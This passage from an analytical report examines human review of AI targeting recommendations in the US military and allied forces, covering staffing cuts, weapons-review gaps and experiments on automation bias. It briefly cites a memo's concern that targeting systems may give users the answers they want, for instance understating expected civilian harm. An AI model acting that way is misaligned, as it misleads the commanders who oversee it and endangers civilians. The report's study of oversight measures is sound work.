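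Without the cuts, staff would have had a better chance of noticing, before the strike in Minab, that the building was a school. But the wrong entry also survived the two and a half years in which the programme was growing, so restoring the 2024 staffing wouldn't guarantee that somebody checks the next wrong entry.

### Lawyers, testers and targeting specialists

Hegseth fired the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025 and described them as "roadblocks" to a president's orders. Defense One reports that he also fired the Navy's top lawyer. But according to *Safeguarding the Role of America’s Military Lawyers* (West, 2026), a paper for the advocacy group Protect Democracy, the Navy's top lawyer had retired early and an acting successor filled the post.

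These officers, called Judge Advocates General, advise the heads of their services on matters such as personnel and legislation. They do not review strikes, and other lawyers work with the commanders who approve targets. The dismissals therefore removed nobody from the targeting cycle, but they may still affect it, because lawyers who advise on strikes can see that superiors whom the secretary regarded as obstructive were dismissed.

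Rank also affects who hears a lawyer's objection. West recounts that in the early 2000s several of the services' top lawyers opposed the abuse of detainees but, as two-star officers, were often too junior to attend the meetings that mattered. Congress began requiring three-star rank for the posts in 2008 and dropped the requirement in a 2017 law. The officers who took over the posts in 2025 had two stars.

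In December 2025 Congress required the secretary to give lawmakers a reason within five days of removing one of these officers. This makes removals more public but doesn't prevent them. Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the lawyer closest to the top of the operational system, also announced his retirement in July 2026, nearly a year before the end of his term. *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026) reports that he gave personal reasons.

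Hegseth has a case for reorganising the legal staff. In his memo of 11 March, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), he complains that uniformed lawyers do work civilians could do, which leaves too few for combat. The memo assigns contracts, property and patents to civilian lawyers and keeps the law of armed conflict, operations and military investigations for judge advocates. It also orders officials to preserve the judge advocates' independence. If the services follow it, a targeting staff could get more legal advice.

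Other decisions have the opposite effect. In August 2025 Hegseth authorised up to 600 military lawyers to work as temporary immigration judges, and the Pentagon lent others to civilian prosecutors. It is unclear how many went. *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026) gives roughly 600, while *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (Novelly, 2026) reports dozens. The higher figure may be the limit Hegseth authorised rather than a count of lawyers sent.

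West describes a military lawyer on loan to prosecutors in Minnesota who had never practised in federal court and received nearly 130 cases in a month. A judge held the lawyer in contempt because the government had repeatedly failed to obey court orders. This is a small civilian example of Elish's moral crumple zone, because superiors set an impossible workload and the person nearest the failure took the penalty.

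The office that checks whether new systems work in realistic conditions has also shrunk. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because the services and their suppliers had an interest in judging their own weapons favorably. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. The stated reasons were that a review had found redundant functions and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The services still have their own test agencies, but an agency inside a service is less free to report findings that embarrass that service. Operators depend on operational testing to learn how often targeting software is wrong in the field.

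The loss of targeting specialists is the hardest to measure. Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, recalled a shortage by 2017, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to publish a count, which may be partly because of how it keeps personnel records. The inspectors found that the services had not finished creating skill identifiers, codes that record a person's training, for civilian harm work. That work draws on targeting and red-team skills. Without such codes, a department can't easily find the people it needs when a war begins, or notice that it has too few.

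| Staff | Earlier figure | Later figure | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian harm programme | About 200 | About 20, if 90% went | Former personnel, in ProPublica |
| Central Command's civilian harm team | 10 or 16 | 1, then "a handful" more | ProPublica; Rose and Allam |
| Operational test office | 94 | 46 | Hegseth's order of May 2025 and press reports |
| Military lawyers lent to civilian posts | Few, mostly on cases tied to the military | Dozens, or up to 600 | West; Novelly; Ioanes |
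| Trained targeting staff | No public count | No public count | Shanahan's recollection |

### Rules written for weapons

Before the US military fields an autonomous weapon, Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing, operator training and, for many designs, approval by some of the Defense Department's most senior officials. These requirements do not apply to software that only recommends targets. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this neglect to a mistaken assumption that such software leaves human judgement intact. They argue that the software shapes the decision before a person reviews any targets, because it determines which ones are shown and in what order.

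Other rules do cover decision support. The department's ethical principles apply to all its AI, and the law of war applies to every strike. But neither requires a named official to certify, before a system goes into use, that its operators can catch its errors. A commander could comply with every American rule on autonomy while giving each reviewer 30 seconds to check a target.

Extending the directive to software that supports decisions would require a careful definition, because even an electronic map does that. It seems sensible to cover only software that names or ranks targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would use the directive to require a named accountable individual for each engagement and logs that investigators can read.

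Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) have found that only a small minority are known to carry out such reviews systematically. The United States hasn't joined, though it reviews its weapons under its own policy. Decision-support software often goes unreviewed because states disagree on whether software that doesn't itself fire a weapon counts as a means or method of warfare.

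Even a state that reviewed such software might miss the problem. Lawyers usually assess a weapon in its normal or expected use. If they examined Maven as 20 trained people use it on 50 targets a day, their conclusion would be little help in judging how the same 20 people would use it on 1,000. For the review to be useful, the lawyers would have to specify the workload they assumed, and the state would have to review the software again when that workload changed.

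American policy in 2026 has put more weight on speed. Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January calls for an "AI-first" force and includes a project to build AI agents for battle management and decision support. It tells officials to make leading companies' newest models available within 30 days of public release, and gives a new board the power to waive requirements that aren't in statute. It also states that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. The test of a targeting staff described earlier, with planted errors at a realistic rate, would take 20 reviewers 56 days for each condition, so under a 30-day deadline operators would have the new model before anyone had finished such a test.

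Hegseth's reasoning has some merit, since an enemy with faster targeting could kill American soldiers before testing is finished. But Directive 3000.09 and the ethical principles are department policy, so the secretary can change them even though he must follow them while they are in force.

Congress has partly filled the gap. The defence act for fiscal 2026 creates a team to develop a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing funded before that framework is ready. A framework for models may also leave out the people who use them, even though two staffs with the same model and different workloads would catch different shares of its errors.

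### What the Pentagon counts and pays for

The figures officials have published on Maven and the Iran war cover targets struck, time saved and the number of users, but not how many target nominations reviewers rejected, how many of those rejections were correct, or how long a review took.

The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting people killed in strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). But an annual total doesn't show which check failed. The abandoned database could have helped commands trace that, because it would have stored every report of harm in one format. In May 2026, the commander of the Iran war said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept. The inspectors' finding that the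 Army had stopped funding the database became public the same day.

These measures affect people even if nobody intends them to. A reviewer who approves 50 sound targets in a day has a visible result, but one who spends the day discovering that a depot is now a clinic has prevented harm that no total will include. If the reviewer is wrong and the delay lets a missile launcher escape, that failure is visible. A reasonable officer could conclude that approving a doubtful target is the safer choice, particularly since the authorities punished nobody in three of the five earlier cases of misidentification.

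Hegseth has encouraged that conclusion. Federal News Network (2026) reported that he wants to judge the Pentagon's legal offices by whether they make the military more lethal. According to an official account published by Joint Base San Antonio, he asked for independent advice "that enables decisive action, not endless process". Advice that stops an unlawful strike can make the military more lethal, since a missile fired at a school can't be used against a launcher. But few lawyers would expect to be promoted for such advice after hearing their former chiefs described as roadblocks.

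The March memo might protect military lawyers a little. It says that reporting lines for performance reviews will reflect that legal superiors, up to the service's Judge Advocate General, direct and control a lawyer's legal work. This could make lawyers less dependent on the commanders whose strikes they question, but it would also tie them more closely to a superior whom the secretary has shown he is willing to remove.

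The argument so far rests on incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it. No public record shows the Pentagon penalising a lawyer or analyst for holding up a particular strike. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Center, told ProPublica that he got into deep trouble after criticising the cuts in newspapers, and the Pentagon put him on leave. But he had publicly challenged a budget decision, so his case doesn't show what happens to a reviewer who privately refuses a target. Promotion records for reviewers with high and low rejection rates would be better evidence, if armed forces kept them.

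In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a fixed-price contract for Maven worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling by $795 million for software licences. A company that sells licences earns more as more people use its product. It also has a general interest in accuracy, because a notorious failure could lose it the next contract. But the published announcements contain no mention of payments for errors that users catch or deductions for wrong nominations. The full contracts aren't public and may contain accuracy requirements. Even if they do, the supplier would have little reason to add a screen that slows its users down unless the customer asked and paid for one.

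### Britain and the Netherlands

Britain's rules have fewer gaps. JSP 936 applies to all AI in defence, including decision support, and Britain is bound by Article 36. But its plans resemble the American ones. The government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. The army has tried out Asgard, a system that the ministry says cuts the time for targeting decisions from hours to minutes. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, questions how much human control will remain and criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm.

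The criticism about records is strong. In 2019 the same group obtained official estimates for four and a half years of British air strikes in Iraq and Syria, which listed 4,315 enemy fighters killed or injured, and one civilian. The American-led coalition, which included Britain, has acknowledged more than 1,400 civilian deaths in that war. British crews may have been more careful than their allies, but such a low figure suggests that the ministry wasn't finding most of the civilian deaths from British strikes. A force that detects almost no civilian harm can't tell whether faster targeting has made its errors more common, even if it names senior officers as accountable.

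The Dutch experience in Iraq showed that the power to refuse a strike isn't enough. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in the town of Hawija. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed much of the neighbourhood, killing at least 70 civilians. The defence minister told parliament that month that no Dutch strike was known to have harmed civilians, and the government acknowledged its role only in 2019.

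A Dutch officer at the coalition's headquarters had held what the allies called a red card, the right to veto any target assigned to Dutch aircraft. On paper, the officer's authority was clear, but the officer depended largely on American intelligence. An independent committee led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager concluded in January 2025 that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on its partners' information and procedures. Parliament could not have learned from the veto rule what the officer had been told about the people living around the factory.

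## Tests of measures meant to improve human review

The Dutch officer in Iraq lacked independent information about the targets, so neither a course on AI nor a longer review of the same file would have helped. Each proposed measure for improving review suits some failures and not others, so it matters which kind of error researchers tested it against, and on whom. Researchers have run many experiments on explanations and on when people see a machine's advice, and a few on training, warnings, planted errors and automatic flags. Nobody seems to have tested workload caps, rejection logs or independent investigations. Most participants were doctors, students or people recruited online, and no published trial appears to have tested any of these measures on a working targeting staff.

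### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation shows the reviewer what a recommendation is based on, such as images and intercepts, while a confidence score gives only a number. Both are appealing partly because they take little of the reviewer's time.

Explanations don't seem to improve decisions on average. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies, with a total of 731 participants, that suggest a reason: explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A link to footage of trucks at a warehouse would meet that condition, but a statement that the traffic there resembles traffic at a known arms store wouldn't, because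 the analyst would have to redo the comparison to check it.

Confidence scores can make people check less. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high, even though they generally gave its predictions too little weight. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the AI's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. If the same held for targeting, staff who used the saved time to handle more targets would make the same proportion of mistakes and be more confident in their decisions.

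The largest military experiment is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a close replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, and explanations reduced this aversion. Making officers readier to approve a strike helps if the recommended target is right but does harm if it is wrong. A commenter on the Schneier on Security page wondered whether participants had been more careful because researchers were watching, given the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza.

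A smaller Australian experiment found no detectable effect of AI advice in either direction. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, had 81 officer cadets act as gunners covering a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips carried labels imitating object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The researchers think the cadets trusted their own eyes, since they could see whether the person held a rifle or a camera. The result may not hold for operators who can't check the advice.

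### Seeing the evidence before the advice

Software can hide its label until the analyst has entered their own. The analyst then has an independent judgement to compare with the software's label, as the West Point cadets did in the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that varied when people saw an AI's answer. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Some saw its answer at once, some only if they asked, and some only if it contradicted the answer they had already given. People in the last group were less likely to follow the AI, including when it was right. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly in any of the experiments.

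For targeting, that could still be a gain. Rejecting a good target usually causes a delay or a missed opportunity, while accepting a bad one can kill a family, so a commander might tolerate several more wrong rejections to avoid one wrong approval. But the effect isn't dependable. *AI Watchdog* also reports that three measures of this type, known as cognitive forcing, failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the versions most effective at reducing overreliance are often frustrating or cumbersome to use.

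An analyst who must first interpret the image unaided also loses much of the time the software was supposed to save at that step.

### Training and warnings

Institutions promise training more often than any other remedy, but the best recent evidence suggests that trained people still do worse when AI advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment.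 If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points.

The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped. But a large problem remained after 20 hours of general training, even with more than 12 minutes for each patient. For the illustrative staff of 20 reviewers, the same course would take 400 hours, or two and a half days of the whole staff's time.

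Training on a system's own known errors might work better, because people would learn which errors to look for. A Patriot crew that had practised with misclassified aircraft would have had a specific reason to doubt the symbol on its screen. No published trial seems to have compared targeting staff who received such training with staff who didn't.

Warnings apply the same idea with much less effort. Vicente and Matute asked students to classify tissue samples for an invented disease with help from a biased AI. Students told the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its errors than students told it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about AI errors also helped, but in the third experiment, students who had been warned still made more mistakes than students who worked without the AI. The effect may be weaker among professionals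 under pressure. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

An armed force that has measured its system's error rate could put the better wording next to each match score tomorrow.

### Planting known errors

Airports have a practical way to measure whether reviewers catch rare errors. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts stored images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real luggage. Many countries require this software. The screener learns immediately that the threat was artificial, and managers use the results to find screeners who miss too many of these threats.

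The planted cases may also improve detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments in which students searched for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, students found 68.0% of the real targets without planted cases and 75.6% with them, with no significant rise in false alarms. But in another, when every planted case contained a T, students became no better at finding an O. A targeting staff that planted only pictures of buses mislabelled as missile launchers could therefore expect little improvement in spotting depots that had become clinics.

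To run such a test, an armed force would build false target folders from past mistakes, such as an embassy listed at its old address, and mix them with real nominations. To keep any planted target from reaching a pilot, the software would have to withdraw each one after review, and a separate official would have to confirm the withdrawal. The folders would also have to look authentic. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that artificial-looking images may make the airport system less effective.

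Planted errors take up little review time. If the illustrative staff received 50 a day with its 1,000 nominations, the average review would fall from 9.6 minutes to 9.1. If reviewers catch about 70% of the errors, one week of testing would measure the staff's catch rate to within about five percentage points. Each reviewer would see only 17 or 18 planted errors that week, so measuring one person as precisely would take about 20 weeks.

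The staff-wide score is also more useful for accountability than individual scores. A low individual score may mean that the reviewer needs training, but a low staff-wide score more likely means that reviewers have too little time or the wrong information. Commanders who receive a low staff-wide score and keep the pace unchanged can't later claim they didn't know about the problem.

### Flags, pauses and caps

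An automatic flag compares a nomination with another source and alerts the reviewer to a problem. It might show that nobody has updated an entry for seven years, or that a public map lists a school at the coordinates.

The closest trial is again medical. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which were seriously wrong. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which of the two aids helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models not sharing the first model's error. In targeting,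 three models reading the same target database probably would share it.

Reviewers can ignore a flag, as commanders reportedly did before the Minab strike. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. A stronger design blocks the action until somebody resolves the problem. Brian Strom and colleagues published a trial of this design in 2010, in which a computer at two Philadelphia hospitals blocked orders for two drugs that interact dangerously. Doctors gave up the order in 57% of cases, compared with 14% under usual practice. But the researchers ended the trial early because the blocks had delayed treatment for four patients. A block on old target data would probably also be more effective than a flag but delay some justified strikes, so an armed force would need to decide in advance who may lift it.

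Minimum review times have weaker support. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) reduced overreliance with forced pauses, but they inserted them according to how much the user trusted the AI, not before every decision. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier visual-search experiment in which making people wait before answering didn't stop them from missing rare targets. A pause gives people time to think or look further, but they may just wait for the button to become active. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) likewise warns that compulsory checks in accounting can use up scarce time or become a formality.

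A minimum review time also needs a cap on workload, or the queue will grow until commanders waive the minimum. At two hours each, 920 of the illustrative staff's 1,000 daily nominations would have to wait, go to other reviewers or never enter the queue. American rules already cap the workload of technicians who examine cervical smears at 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows 4.8 minutes for each slide. This is a precedent for regulating reviewers' workload, but it doesn't show what the right number would be for targets.

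### Separate sources, logs and outside investigators

A second reviewer who uses separate sources would avoid many shared errors, but the evidence for this comes mainly from calculation. In trials of double reading, both people usually review the same image. Becker and colleagues report mixed results on whether double reading helps with rare targets. The second review can take as long as the first, or longer if it requires a new drone flight.

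Commanders could use logs of rejections and reasons to see how often reviewers disagree with the software and why. The design of the logs could also change what reviewers do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. A form that requires a paragraph for every rejection but one click for every approval would therefore encourage approval. Requiring a short reason for both would make the effort more equal. At one minute per reason, 1,000 nominations would take up about a tenth of the illustrative staff's day.

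Independent investigation takes no time from a reviewer before a strike, but it helps only if the findings reach the people choosing the next targets. It is hard to test in a trial, and armed forces often don't investigate their strikes. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. A joint investigation by The Independent and Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of an air strike in which officials had acknowledged using AI-assisted targeting.

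### When every database is wrong

Suppose a building was an arms depot until 2019 and is now a clinic. The target database still lists it as a depot, two other databases have copied the entry, and the no-strike list has no entry for the address. The software recommends a strike, and each reviewer checks all four sources.

| Measure | Could it catch the clinic? |
|---|---|
| Explanation or confidence score | Probably not. Three matching entries would make the recommendation look stronger |
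| Training or a warning | Only if it prompts the reviewer to look outside the databases |
| Own judgement first | Possibly, if the reviewer has recent imagery and the site looks like a clinic |
| Planted errors | Not directly, but planted former depots would reveal that reviewers miss them |
| Second reviewer, same databases | Almost certainly not |
| Second reviewer, separate sources | Probably, with new imagery or somebody who knows the town |
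| Flag on old data | Yes, unless copying the entry gave it a new date |
| Flag on conflict with public maps | Yes, if the clinic appears on them |
| Minimum time or cap | Only by leaving time to consult another source |
| Log or investigation | Not before the strike, though either might prevent the next one |

The measures that work best here bring in information from outside the databases or show how old the information is. The date on the flag should be when somebody last observed the site. If the software instead records when somebody last copied the entry, a seven-year-old observation can look like last month's.

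Combining measures helps, but only if people act on them. If the age flag detects 60% of 100 errors like this one and the map flag independently detects half, 20 get past both. If a second reviewer with new imagery then catches half of those, 10 remain. But if commanders bypass the flags on half of all targets, 60 errors reach the second reviewer and 30 remain.

### What reformers propose

The proposals for changing institutions mostly describe the conditions for good review without giving numbers. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), by Khyati Singh, sets three tests. The operator must be able to explain why the system recommended a target and what the system can't distinguish, such as a weapon from a shovel. The operator must have enough time for a meaningful legal assessment. A human must make the final decision, with authority to dismiss even a recommendation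 the system rates as high-confidence.

Singh calls for realistic time standards but doesn't suggest any. A force could set them by planting errors and measuring how many its reviewers catch in 10 minutes, 30 minutes and two hours. The minimum would be the point after which reviewers catch few additional errors. The test of authority is easier to apply but proves less, since the Dutch officer with the veto would have passed it.

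In their memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call for more than a named person and a log. They would require people to review each AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. They would also require training for operators, commanders and technical staff on the ways these systems fail, such as giving users the answers they want, for instance by understating expected civilian harm. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, four half-hour reviews of each target would occupy 85 people working eight-hour days. The United States could staff this, but if all four reviewers read the same folder, much of the effort would be wasted.

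In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) recommend that developers identify legal duties while planning a system, design it so that investigators can audit it, test it for its purpose, and train operators before deployment. They also recommend repeated legal reviews, because a system's use can change after approval, as Maven's did when its operators adapted it for targeting. Their approach would catch that kind of change, but they concede that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed a formal weapons review. They think the problem was more how the military used the systems.

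Marijan, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, asks governments to give commanders and operators enough training, time, authority and institutional support to question recommendations. She also wants records of their decisions that outsiders can review. These measures come close to effective review, but if a recommendation rests on a database error, even a well-supported operator may see only that database.

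### What slowing down may cost

Most of these measures take time, which an enemy may use. A launcher that escapes during a two-hour review can fire on a city that night. A slower campaign may also last longer, and civilians die in long wars from hunger and disease as well as bombs. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, whichever side uses human-AI systems more effectively can expect a competitive advantage. Dobos and colleagues set out a related argument that forces able to handle the pace of a modern war are more likely to keep their strikes within the law.

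This can be right. If a longer review of 100 suspected launchers prevents five wrong strikes that would each have killed ten civilians, it saves 50 lives. But if each launcher that escapes because of the delay goes on to kill two people on average, the review leads to more deaths than it prevents once more than 25 escape. AI may save less time than it seems to, though. Amoroso and colleagues point out, in discussing nuclear early warning, that the time people need to verify an AI's output can cancel the time it saved.

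The argument is much weaker for planned strikes on fixed sites. A factory or headquarters doesn't move, and staff can check its entry months before a war, when checking delays nothing. Checking 13,000 targets for an hour each per year would take about seven full-time analysts, although the whole database is presumably much larger. Amoroso and colleagues would slow the process only where people make high-stakes judgements, which fits this distinction better than one minimum time for every target.

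A strike on a fixed site can still be urgent, for example when a missile crew is about to leave a warehouse. For such strikes and for moving targets, armed forces would have to rely on measures that take little time at the moment of decision, such as error rates measured in advance, practice with planted mistakes and investigation afterwards. They would also have to monitor how often staff call a target urgent, since the strike cell in Syria reportedly cited self-defence to avoid review. A log could record who declared the urgency and on what evidence. If the share of urgent strikes jumped soon after a force introduced minimum review times, investigators would have good reason to suspect that staff were avoiding the required review.
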